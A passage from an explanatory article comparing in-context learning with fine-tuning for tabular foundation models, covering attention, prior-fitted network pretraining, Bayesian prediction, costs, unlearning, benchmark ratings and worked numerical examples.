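# In-context adaptation versus fine-tuning: can a model learn from rows in its context without changing its weights?

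## What is the difference between adapting through context and adapting through weights?

Fine-tuning and in-context learning both adapt a pretrained machine-learning model to a new task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the examples as input, alongside the case to predict, every time the model runs. The term "in-context learning" comes from work on language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task into the input of OpenAI's GPT-3 and had it complete one more. They reported that fine-tuning a language model usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

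Researchers have since built models that do the same with tables of data. Tables are good for comparing the two methods, since the same rows can be used as training data or as input. This was hardly possible with GPT-3 because its input could hold only 2,048 tokens (word fragments), far too few for an ordinary fine-tuning set.

### Tables, weights and attention

A table has one row per case, such as a loan, and one column per feature, such as the borrower's income. Another column, the label, holds the value to predict. Predicting a category, such as whether the loan was repaid, is called classification, and predicting a number is called regression. Context rows are the rows, normally with known labels, that a model takes as input and learns from. The query row is the one whose label the model must predict.

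A neural network turns a row into a prediction through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are its weights, or parameters. A loss function measures the gap between the predictions and the known labels. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Pretraining consists of many such steps on broad data, before the model is applied to a specific task. Google pretrained its tabular model TabFM on synthetic tables alone (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026, *TabFM*).

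The usual baseline on tables is gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees trained from scratch on each new table, with each tree fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN family of tabular models, describes boosted trees as the default for decades and reports that pretrained models overtook them on small and medium benchmarks only within the past year. Boosted trees are still hard to beat with well-chosen settings. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) got a boosted-tree model to seventh place among 58 methods on a benchmark of 142 tables, ahead of TabPFN-3 and behind six newer pretrained models.

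Nearest-neighbour prediction needs no training at all. It keeps the labelled rows, finds the few most similar to the query row and averages their labels. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks used for both text and tables, is a softer relative of it. The query row supplies a vector $q$, each context row $i$ supplies a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

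$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A row whose key lines up with the query gets a large share and the others get little. Language models apply this between the words of a text. Kossen, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Between Datapoints*, applied it between the rows of a dataset, and current tabular models do so too. In TabFM a mask lets only labelled rows act as keys, so the features of one query row have no effect on the prediction for another.

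Researchers score the predictions in several ways. Accuracy is the share of query rows that get the right class. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive row gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Elo is a rating fitted to pairwise wins and losses between methods on the same tables, and a 400-point lead corresponds to ten expected wins for every loss. Elo does not account for the size of a win, and ratings are comparable only within one pool of methods and tables. TabPFN-3, for example, rates 1,279 in the comparison by Chistyakov and colleagues and 1,642 on the classification tables of Kong and colleagues.

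### The two routes as functions

Write $D$ for the labelled rows of the new table and $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning first computes new weights from $D$ and then predicts with those:

$$\theta_D = \text{Train}(\theta_0, D), \qquad \hat{y} = f(x;\, \theta_D).$$

In-context learning skips the training step and makes $D$ an argument of the function:

$$\hat{y} = f(x, D;\, \theta_0).$$

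Kossen and colleagues drew the same contrast in probabilities, between $p(y \mid x; \theta)$ and $p(y \mid x, D; \theta)$. After fine-tuning, what the model has learned about the table is in the difference between $\theta_D$ and $\theta_0$, so the owner can discard the table. A frozen model's weights stay fixed during the task and contain nothing about the table, so the model needs the rows, or something computed from them, for every prediction.

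In practice, a model that adapts through context often stores that context in a cache. In models like TabPFN-3, the keys and values of the context rows do not depend on the query row, so the software can compute them once and store them. *Weights & Caches* (2026) says that fitting TabPFN-3.5, the successor model, stores the context rows in the cache, and that prediction reads only the cache. From the outside this looks much like an ordinary trained model, but no gradient step produced the cache, and it grows with the number of rows, which weights do not.

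The simple formula for fine-tuning leaves out the context rows that a fine-tuned tabular foundation model normally still takes. With them, the prediction is $f(x, D; \theta_D)$, so the table is used twice, once to tune the weights and once as context. Comparisons on tables are therefore normally between a frozen model with context and a tuned model with context.

### A worked example

For example, three context rows have $x = 1, 2, 4$ with labels 10, 20 and 40, and a query row has $x = 2$. The labels follow $y = 10x$, so the right answer is 20.

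For the context route, let each row's share be proportional to $\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$. The distances from the query are 1, 0 and 2, which gives raw weights of 0.368, 1 and 0.018, summing to 1.386. The prediction is

$$\frac{0.368 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot 20 + 0.018 \cdot 40}{1.386} \approx 17.6.$$

To adapt through weights, we can train the model $y = wx$ from $w = 0$, with half the mean squared error as the loss. The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 20 + 4 \cdot 40)/3 = -70$. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 7, so the prediction for $x = 2$ is $7 \cdot 2 = 14$.

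Now halve every label. The weighted average comes out at about 8.8 the next time anyone computes it. The tuned model still has $w = 7$ and still predicts 14, and it will go on doing so until someone trains it again. Deleting the row at $x = 2$ from the original table has a similar effect:

| Change to the rows | Right answer | Context route | Tuned model, left alone | Tuned model, one new step from $w = 0$ |
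|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 17.6 | 14 | 14 |
| Every label halved | 10 | 8.8 | 14 | 7 |
| Row at $x = 2$ deleted | 20 | 11.4 | 14 | 17 |

The gap between 17.6 and 14 does not show which route is more accurate, because a second gradient step on the original rows would give 18.2 and a third 19.5. The deletion also shows a weakness of plain averaging. Without a close neighbour, the average relies heavily on the row at $x = 1$ and falls to 11.4, while the retrained line does better than before. At $x = 8$ the average would stay at about 40, because it cannot go outside the range of the labels, whereas the fully trained line gives 80. Real tabular models pass the rows through many layers and are less limited than one weighted average. As in this example, though, a change to the rows affects a frozen model's next prediction, but changes a tuned model's weights only through more training.

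### What each route costs

Fine-tuning takes most of its time before the first prediction. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (Ning, Biloš and colleagues, 2026) measured the total time for fitting and prediction on the 51 tables of the TabArena benchmark. Frozen TabPFN-3 took 1.66 GPU-hours when it averaged 32 predictions per row instead of the default eight. A light form of fine-tuning took 6.61 GPU-hours, mostly for fitting, and its prediction time was close to that of the frozen model at its default setting.

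In-context learning requires extra computation at prediction time because, without a cache, each call processes the whole context again. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of context rows. A cache avoids most of this work. Prior Labs reports that building one for a million rows takes about 107 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and that predictions from it run 10 to 1,000 times faster than a full pass. But for a million rows, the cache takes about 7 GB of memory for each of the eight predictions that TabPFN-3 averages by default. By comparison, the model's 58 million weights would fit in a quarter of a gigabyte at ordinary precision. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has roughly four times as many weights, but its cache is about the same size, and its cached predictions for a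 single query row take as long as TabPFN-3's.

Prediction from context takes longer per row when rows arrive one at a time than when they arrive in batches. Prior Labs reports 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row for batches of 100 rows, with a single predictor and no preprocessing. Chistyakov and colleagues timed one row at a time and found that TabPFN-3 took 243 to 3,308 milliseconds, depending on whether and where it kept a cache, while their boosted trees took 4.4 milliseconds. The figures are compatible, since a batch of 100 rows at 3 milliseconds each takes 300 milliseconds. The delay would matter to a payment system that must approve single transactions, but a hospital that scores its patients overnight would barely notice it.

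Adapting to a changed row through context requires no training, but it does require computation. The context rows in TabPFN-3 attend only to one another, so a change in one row alters the stored keys and values of the rest, and the software has to rebuild the cache. This takes the most computation on data streams, where a new labelled row arrives after every prediction. *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026) notes that the problem there shifts from updating the model to managing its context. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) measured the time per prediction when a model encodes nearly the same context again at each step. On GPUs, TabFM averaged 167 milliseconds and TabICL, another tabular model, averaged 58. An adaptive random forest, which updates its trees as data arrive, needed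 6.3 milliseconds on ordinary processors, and a nearest-neighbour learner needed 0.45. Some of the tabular models' time is due to their current design. The same researchers built small models that reuse the encoded rows, which kept the time per prediction nearly constant as the memory grew, with accuracy close to that of full re-encoding.

Deletion matters when a person has a legal right to have their data removed. The strict standard is exact unlearning, which *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines as producing the same distribution of models as training without the deleted rows. The straightforward way to meet this standard with a fine-tuned model is to retrain it. Training several models on separate parts of the data reduces the retraining to the one model that used the row, but every prediction then has to run all of them. With a frozen model, the owner removes the row from the context.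 This is sufficient only if the row was not in the pretraining data, which is guaranteed when that data is synthetic. If the context rows were chosen using the whole table, they must also be chosen again without the deleted row.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, worked out when the saving is worth having for language models, where examples in the input make every prediction dearer. With $U$ for the cost of one deletion and $I$ for the cost of one prediction, the two routes break even at

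$$\frac{U_{\text{tuned}} - U_{\text{context}}}{I_{\text{context}} - I_{\text{tuned}}}$$

predictions per deletion request. On one task, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, two examples in the context were the cheaper choice below about 5,200 predictions per request. More examples raise the cost of each prediction and bring the break-even point down. So in-context learning suits data that change often relative to how often anyone asks for a prediction, and fine-tuning suits the reverse, at least on cost.

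### Methods between the two

Many methods mix the two routes. Retrieval keeps the weights frozen and chooses which stored rows go into the context for each query row. Other methods learn the context rows by gradient descent on the input. TuneTables, for example, trains a small set of artificial rows that compress the table. *VIP-COP* (Chen, Ding and Akoglu, 2026) classes this as a form of prompt optimisation. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model but trains only a small set of numbers, such as the low-rank additions of LoRA or the 12,672 multipliers that Ning and colleagues added to the 58 million weights of TabPFN-3. Test-time training updates the weights on data that arrive once the model is in use.

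Training fewer numbers saves storage but little time. Ning and colleagues found that their multipliers took about as long to fit as the full set of weights, presumably because each gradient step still has to run through the whole network. But one copy of the model can serve many tables, with about 50 kilobytes of corrections for each. Distillation can later convert adaptation through context into adaptation through weights. Prior Labs offers to train a small network or a set of trees to imitate TabPFN-3 on one table, and the result runs on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond.

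### "Zero-shot" and "non-parametric"

Papers on tables often use the words "zero-shot" and "frozen", and both can mislead a newcomer. In language-model research, "zero-shot" usually means that the model gets an instruction and no examples. Kong and colleagues call TabFM a zero-shot model, yet its input includes labelled rows from the table it predicts on, up to 16,384 rows in pretraining. Here "zero" refers to the number of gradient updates. Brown and colleagues had earlier warned in a footnote that the term is ambiguous when a model gets demonstrations at prediction time. Aguiar (2026) writes in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* that "Frozen does not mean label free." In that study, a frozen TabFM predicted people's choices in economic experiments from a context that included 100 labelled outcomes of the target task.

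A model of this kind needs labelled rows to make useful predictions. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compared a language model with TabPFN-3-Plus, a commercial version of TabPFN-3, and assigned the latter chance-level performance at zero labelled rows because it has no true zero-shot mode. A language model can do better because it can use the meaning of column names such as "income" and "repaid". *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) reports that TabuLa-8B, a language model fine-tuned on many tables, beat random guessing by 5 to 25 percentage points without labelled rows from the new table. For a model that keeps its weights fixed but reads labelled rows, "frozen" is a safer term than "zero-shot".

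In statistics, as Kossen and colleagues explain, a "non-parametric" model is one whose predictions depend explicitly on the training data, so the term can apply even to a network with millions of parameters. Nearest neighbours is one such model. The weighted average in the worked example is another, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator of 1964, and it is very close to attention. If $q$ and $k$ have length one, then $\|q - k\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q \cdot k$, so a weight that decays exponentially with squared distance is proportional to an exponential of the dot product. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses this identity to derive attention from the Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

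The model's parameters determine how similarity between rows is measured. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical estimator uses a fixed distance between features, whereas attention learns from labels which differences between rows matter. The width of the weighting is also learnable. In the worked example, a very narrow weighting would return the label of the nearest row, 20, and a very broad one would return the mean of all three, 23.3. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that pretraining amounts to choosing this width to suit the tasks in the pretraining data. The weights then hold a general rule for using the facts supplied by the rows. TabPFN-3 follows this pattern explicitly in classification, where its last step is an attention-weighted average of the context labels.

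"Non-parametric memory" extends the idea to any store of examples or documents that a model consults at prediction time. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) paired a language model, whose weights it called parametric memory, with a searchable collection of text, and showed that replacing the collection updated what the system could answer. According to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), compressing such a store into weights makes it quicker to use, but adding or revising a fact then requires retraining or rebuilding the memory.

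## How is a model trained to learn from rows it has never seen?

A model can use context rows only if its frozen weights already contain a method for doing so. Training on one prediction task does not produce such a method, so researchers train the model on many tasks, each with its own dataset, until it can learn a new task from a few examples. This approach, called meta-learning, predates tabular foundation models.

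### Learning a starting point or learning the whole mapping

In 2017 Finn, Abbeel and Levine published model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt. In each round, the algorithm takes a gradient step on some examples of a task and measures the loss of the adjusted weights on other examples of the same task. It then changes the starting weights $\theta$ to reduce that later loss, summed over tasks $t$:

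$$\min_\theta \sum_t L_t^{\text{query}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t^{\text{context}}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At test time, the user takes the same kind of gradient step on the labelled rows of the new task and predicts with the new weights. So MAML is a way of making fine-tuning fast.

The model $y = wx$ from the earlier example, with rows at $x = 1, 2$ and $4$, shows how a good starting value of $w$ helps. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ 70% of the way to the true slope. If half of all tasks have a slope of 8 and half have a slope of 12, the best starting value for MAML is $w = 10$. On a table with slope 12, one step from 10 gives 11.4, while one step from zero gives 8.4.

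Conditional neural processes, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018, take no gradient steps at test time. One network turns each labelled example into a vector, and the method averages these vectors. A second network maps the average and the features of a query to a predicted distribution. Averaging gives every example the same influence whatever the query is, so later versions replaced it with attention.

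Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022, also map a dataset straight to predictions. A PFN is a transformer trained on artificial datasets drawn from a distribution that the researchers choose, called the prior. TabPFN applied the idea to tables, and most tabular foundation models since then are also PFNs.

### The training loop

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a technical report on the tabular models of the company Neuralk-AI, sets out the procedure in a form that fits most current models:

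1. Sample a data-generating process $\phi$ from the prior. This is usually a structural causal model, a random graph without loops in which each node is a noisy random function of its parent nodes.
2. Run the process once per row to make a table. Some nodes supply the features, one supplies the label and the rest stay hidden.
3. Split the rows into labelled context rows $D$ and query rows.
4. Have the network predict the query labels from $D$ and the query features. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$, averaged over the query rows. Take a gradient step on the network's weights.
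5. Discard the table and start again.

The network never gets $\phi$ as input, so it can predict well only by inferring what matters about the process from $D$. It has to do this again for each table, because each comes from a different process. After pretraining, the user's table replaces the sampled one.

Training can take tens of millions of tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training schedule of TabICLv2, an open model that it builds on. The schedule runs for 500,000 steps on tables of 1,024 rows, then 40,000 steps on tables of up to 10,240 rows and 10,000 steps on tables of up to 60,000. At 64 tables per step, that makes about 35 million tables. Small tables come first because long ones take more compute to process. Training TabAbax on the same three-stage schedule took roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU-hours.

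For regression, TabICLv2, TabAbax and Seldon replace the log-likelihood with a loss on 999 predicted quantiles, the values below which 0.1%, 0.2% and so on of the outcomes should fall. The same reasoning applies, because this loss is lowest on average when the model predicts the quantiles of the distribution derived below.

### Why the result is a Bayesian prediction

Suppose a statistician knew the prior $p(\phi)$ and had all the computing time in the world. Given the context rows, they would work out how probable each process now is and average the predictions of all processes with those probabilities. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

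$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

For any realistic prior, this integral is intractable. But the training loop approximates it without ever computing it. The expected loss for a given context $D$ and query $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, D)}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big] = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big).$$

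The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal statistician, and it does not depend on the weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So the loss is lowest when $q_\theta(y \mid x, D) = p(y \mid x, D)$ for every dataset that the prior can produce.

In the example with slopes of 8 and 12, suppose that the labels have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 and that the context is a single row with $x = 1$ and $y = 11$. This label is $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely under a slope of 12 as under a slope of 8, so the slope of 12 has a probability of 0.73. The mean prediction at $x = 2$ is then $2 \cdot (0.73 \cdot 12 + 0.27 \cdot 8) \approx 21.8$. A perfectly trained PFN would return this value in one pass.

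If the new table has a slope of 20, though, no number of context rows will help the ideal predictor. As rows are added, its posterior concentrates on a slope of 12, so it predicts 24 at $x = 2$, where the right answer is 40. A real network might do better or worse, because tables like this one almost never come up in training and the loss hardly constrains what the network does with them. The guarantee therefore holds on average over tables drawn from the prior. It also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive and that training finds it. No theorem guarantees good predictions on real tables. Researchers hope that real tables resemble the synthetic ones, and they use benchmarks to check.

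### Designing the synthetic tables

Much of the work on these models consists of broadening the prior. TabICL added tree ensembles to the functions in the causal graphs, which gives the synthetic data the step-shaped relations that boosted trees fit well. Half of Seldon's training tables have missing cells. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating functions, so it added more of them to TabPFN-3's prior, along with spatial and time-ordered data.

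Cheng and colleagues tested how much a better prior helps on its own. They kept the architecture of TabICLv2 and changed only the synthetic data. For example, they made class frequencies as uneven as in real data and dropped a step that distorted regression targets. On the TabArena benchmark, the Elo rating rose from 1,688 to 1,916 for regression, but only from 1,571 to 1,583 for classification. The regression gain is large, but it was measured on only 13 tables.

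Seldon's and TabICLv2's developers also discard synthetic tables whose label the features cannot predict. This saves training time, but Cheng and colleagues warn that it may leave the model poorly prepared for noisy tables with a weak signal, and many real tables are like that.

### Training on real tables

A real table has only one intended label, so using that label alone would give few training tasks. TabDPT is a model pretrained on real tables, and its training procedure creates more tasks by picking a random column as the label at each step and some of the other columns as features. A table with $k$ columns has $k$ choices of label and $2^{k-1}$ subsets of the remaining columns, which gives 5,120 tasks for 10 columns and more than 10 million for 20.

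Real data can contain patterns that nobody thought to put into a prior, but there are far fewer real tables than synthetic ones, and developers have to keep the benchmark tables out of the training set. Some developers combine the two sources. Real-TabPFN, for example, continues the pretraining of TabPFN v2 on curated real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) explicitly avoids this step in favour of better synthetic training. Neither source has a clear advantage so far. In the October 2026 TabArena table that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, TabDPT-1.3 has a rating of 1,517 and TabICLv2 has 1,561, with overlapping error bars.

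To find out how much variety pretraining needs, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of a single table in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained 88 models from scratch, each on one real table with random target columns, and tested every model on 107 other datasets, 72 for classification and 35 for regression. Many of the models worked, including one trained only on MNIST (images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table of pixel values), which did well at predicting Californian house prices. Another, trained on a table of colleges, came close to the performance of a random forest fitted separately to each test dataset.

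A training table that helped with one test dataset tended to help with the others too. Training on tables from the same subject area as the test dataset brought no advantage, which is evidence against the idea that these models carry over facts about a domain.

To find out what makes a table good for pretraining, Shaheen and colleagues predicted each model's average score from simple properties of its training table. These properties explained about two thirds of the variation in scores. The number of features was by far the best predictor, and the number of rows predicted almost nothing. With only 88 tables this is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also tested the effect directly by shrinking the colleges table. Removing about 70% of its columns lowered the resulting model's performance to that of a linear model, while removing 70% of its rows instead left performance close to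 that of the random forest.

Columns matter because they can be combined into many tasks, each with its own label and features. In a further test, Shaheen and colleagues kept the rows and columns of several tables fixed and limited how many of these tasks the model could train on. With five tasks, the AUC was barely above the chance level of 0.5, but with tens of thousands it was good on every table they tried. Training on more tasks therefore improves transfer even when the tables get no wider.

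The lesson carries over to larger collections, but narrow tables are still useful there. They are poor training data by themselves but add tasks that the wide ones lack. On a corpus of 1,732 real tables, keeping only those with at least 30 features lowered the model's $R^2$ on regression, the share of the variation that it explains, from 0.815 to 0.789. Cleaning within tables worked better. The best variant removed columns that nearly duplicated others and skipped tables left with fewer than five features, which raised $R^2$ to 0.828. Removing duplicate tables made no difference.

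Shaheen and colleagues regard all this as a problem for the Bayesian account. A prior made of handwritten digits does not include house prices, yet the model handles them. They also cite tests by Klötergens and colleagues, in which current models made sets of predictions that no single joint distribution over the columns could produce, although approximation error alone would cause some inconsistency of this kind. Their objection is strong against the claim that PFNs work on real tables *because* the prior covers them, but it does not affect the derivation, which applies only to tables from the training distribution. Shaheen and colleagues propose instead that pretraining teaches a general method of finding relevant context rows and combining their labels. They concede that models with broad priors may still do something close to Bayesian inference, and their own experiments used only real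 training data.

### One forward pass

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans with 20 features each, and wants TabPFN-3 to predict whether a new loan will be repaid. According to Prior Labs' report, the model first encodes the table, then processes it in three stages.

The encoding turns each cell into a vector by combining its value with those of two other columns in the same row, which helps the model tell apart columns with similar distributions. In the context rows, it also adds a vector for the row's label to every cell. The new loan has no label, so its cells don't get this vector.

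Next, the model processes each column separately. A set of 128 learned vectors, called inducing points, attends to the column's context cells. Every cell in the column then attends to these 128 vectors instead of to every other cell. The vector for an income of 40,000 can then reflect whether that income is high or low in this table and how income relates to repayment.

The model then adds a few summary vectors to each row, four in TabPFN-3, which exchange information with the row's cells. It joins these summary vectors into a single vector of 512 numbers that represents the whole loan. After this step, the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of features.

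In the last and deepest stage, the 1,000 context vectors attend to one another and the new loan attends to them. The prediction is an attention-weighted average of the 1,000 labels. The result depends slightly on column order because of how the encoding groups columns. The software reduces this effect by repeating the pass with the columns shuffled and averaging the results.

### Cells, columns and rows

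The main difference between architectures is how long they keep the individual cells. TabPFN v1 had one vector per row from the start. TabPFN v2 gave every cell its own vector and alternated attention between the cells of a row and the cells of a column. This improved accuracy, but attention over the rows, which takes computation proportional to the square of the number of rows, has to run once for every column. For 10,000 rows and 20 columns, that is 2 billion pairs of cells per layer, compared with 100 million pairs when each row has one vector.

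TabICL introduced the compromise, which TabPFN-3 adopted, of processing the columns, then the rows, and then compressing each row into a vector before the stage that needs the most compute. Prior Labs notes that this compression can become a bottleneck in tables with both many rows and many features, since what the vector keeps about a row is fixed before the model compares that row with others.

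Several newer models therefore do more computation before compressing. TabFM, Seldon and NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular alternate between column and row blocks several times, while TabICL goes through each stage once. Neuralk-AI puts TabPFN-3.5 in this group too, but *TabPFN-3.5* describes the overall design as unchanged from TabPFN-3. Cheng and colleagues gave TabICLv2 a second pass over columns and rows and a new encoding of numbers as sine and cosine waves. On top of their improved prior, these two changes together added 64 Elo points in classification and 108 in regression, but they did not test each change separately.

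One of Neuralk-AI's tests suggests that the wave encoding helps when tiny differences in a number matter. In this test, the label is the sign of $\sin(50x)$, with 5% of the labels flipped. TabICLv2, which feeds the plain number into the network, scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Seldon, which uses the wave encoding, scored 91.7%, and the best possible score was 94.5%.

In another test, the label is whether the number of ones among eight binary features is odd or even. No group of seven or fewer features carries any information about the label. Seldon reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, TabFM 93.8% and Kumo-Tabular only 67.4%. Seldon and Kumo-Tabular have the same size and a very similar architecture, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from their training tables. The company designed these tests for its own report, and real tables rarely look like this, but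 the results show that a model with a high average rank can still do badly on some patterns.

### Sizes and limits

The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows, and the current one handles a million.

| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters (classification / regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million / none |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million / 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million / 10 million |
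| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million / 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million, one model for both |

For TabPFN-3, these limits mark the range in which Prior Labs found leading results, but the model may still run on larger tables. It can take 2,000 features if the table has no more than 100,000 rows. Stated limits also vary by source and date. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) originally gave a limit of 50,000 rows for that version, not 100,000. The pretraining schedule doesn't set a hard limit either. TabICLv2 rescales its attention according to the number of rows. According to the abstract of *TabICLv2*, this lets the model work on larger tables without compute-intensive training on them.

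Among the other models, Seldon has 213 million parameters for classification and TabAbax has about 29 million. A large model is not always necessary, since Seldon-Mini, with only 27 million parameters, came seventh among 109 entries on TabArena in November 2026. The models also differ in how many classes they support, with a maximum of ten for TabFM and 160 for TabPFN-3.

### How they compare with boosted trees

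*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a continuously maintained benchmark, because fixed benchmarks go out of date as new models appear. Its 51 tables have between 748 and 150,000 rows. The newer benchmark BeyondArena has 142 tables and adds very small and very large tables, text columns, and test rows from later periods or unseen groups. The ratings below come from the October 2026 tables in Cheng and colleagues' report. "Tuned" means that many settings were tried on each table and the best models were averaged.

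| Method | TabArena Elo | BeyondArena Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabFM | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 1,233 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| RealMLP, tuned (neural network trained on each table) | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,113 |

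Ratings are comparable only within a column. Kumo-Tabular leads tuned LightGBM by 547 points on TabArena, or about 23 wins for every loss, and by 279 points on BeyondArena, or five wins for every loss. TabICLv2, released in February 2026, loses almost all of its advantage over LightGBM on BeyondArena, the broader benchmark.

The top rankings change from month to month. By 16 November, a newer version of LimiX-2 had scored 1,998 on TabArena, Kumo-Tabular had scored 1,971, and Seldon was fourth with 1,904. Seldon's 95% interval overlaps those of the three entries above it, so none of the four is a clear winner. The gap between these models and the boosted trees is much larger than this uncertainty.

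The new models also save tuning time. *TabPFN-3.5* reports a median fitting time per 1,000 training rows of 1.8 seconds for its model, 417 seconds for tuned LightGBM and 1,346 seconds for tuned CatBoost, another boosted-tree library. The tree figures come from earlier measurements by TabArena, but the difference is too large to depend on the details of measurement. TabPFN-3.5 is still slower at prediction, taking 0.44 seconds per 1,000 rows compared with 0.04 for a single tuned CatBoost model.

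The evidence is less settled for very large tables. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 tables of 100,000 to a million rows, but the company selected those tables itself and limited them to at most 200 features. *TabPFN-3.5* ranks tuned neural networks above its own model on the large tables of BeyondArena. All of these ratings are for frozen models, and fine-tuning can raise some of them.

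## What does the model do with the labelled rows in its context?

Pretraining rewards a network for accurate predictions but doesn't specify how it should compute them from the context rows. Researchers have proposed three accounts: the network may approximate Bayesian inference, it may run a learning algorithm such as gradient descent during the forward pass, or it may find similar context rows and average their labels. These accounts can overlap because the Bayesian one describes the predictions, not the steps that produce them, so a network could approximate the Bayesian answer by either of the other two methods.

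### What each account predicts

If the Bayesian account is right, a well-trained network should match the exact posterior predictive distribution where this can be computed. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) tested this with Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions for which the exact answer has a formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as the network trained on more datasets. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for a statistical estimation problem with a prior simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimate. Both tests used data from the training distribution, and the Bayesian guarantee covers only such data.

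The gradient-descent account rests on a construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They removed the softmax from attention, so that the weight of each context row is a plain dot product. Let the key of row $i$ be its features $x_i$, its value be its label $y_i$, and the query be the features $x$ of the query row. With a scaling factor of $\eta/n$ for $n$ rows, the layer's output is

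$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = \Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x = w_1 \cdot x.$$

The vector $w_1$ equals the weights of a linear model after one gradient step from zero, with learning rate $\eta$ and half the mean squared error as the loss. For the earlier rows at $x = 1, 2, 4$ with labels 10, 20 and 40, a learning rate of 0.1 gives $w_1 = 7$ and a prediction of 14 at $x = 2$. The tuned model gave the same prediction after one step, but here none of the network's weights have changed.

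A second layer can take a second gradient step if the first layer also subtracts its own predictions from the context labels. The remainders are 3, 6 and 12, and the same sum over them adds 4.2 to the prediction, bringing it to 18.2. Two gradient steps give the same result.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such a layer on random linear regression tasks, and the trained layer matched the construction almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that, on linear regression data, this solution minimises the pretraining loss for a single linear layer. The two accounts agree here because one gradient step is the best approximation to the Bayesian answer that such a small network can represent. Real tabular models have softmax attention and nonlinear layers, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their linear results to explain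 only a limited part of in-context learning.

If a model fits something like a regression in its forward pass, it should be able to predict beyond the range of the context labels, and its activations might contain the fitted coefficients. If it mainly retrieves and averages, it should attend to rows that resemble the query row, and its predictions should stay close to those rows' labels, as the weighted average did in the earlier example.

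### The case for retrieval

Shaheen and colleagues found that a model trained on one table can predict on unrelated ones, and they argue that such models work mostly by retrieval. In their first test, they gave each of their 88 single-table models up to 1,024 labelled rows from a classification dataset, followed by the same rows without labels. A model that can find the matching row and copy its label should do very well, though averaging over other rows may lower its accuracy somewhat. If it ignores the context, it should do no better than chance.

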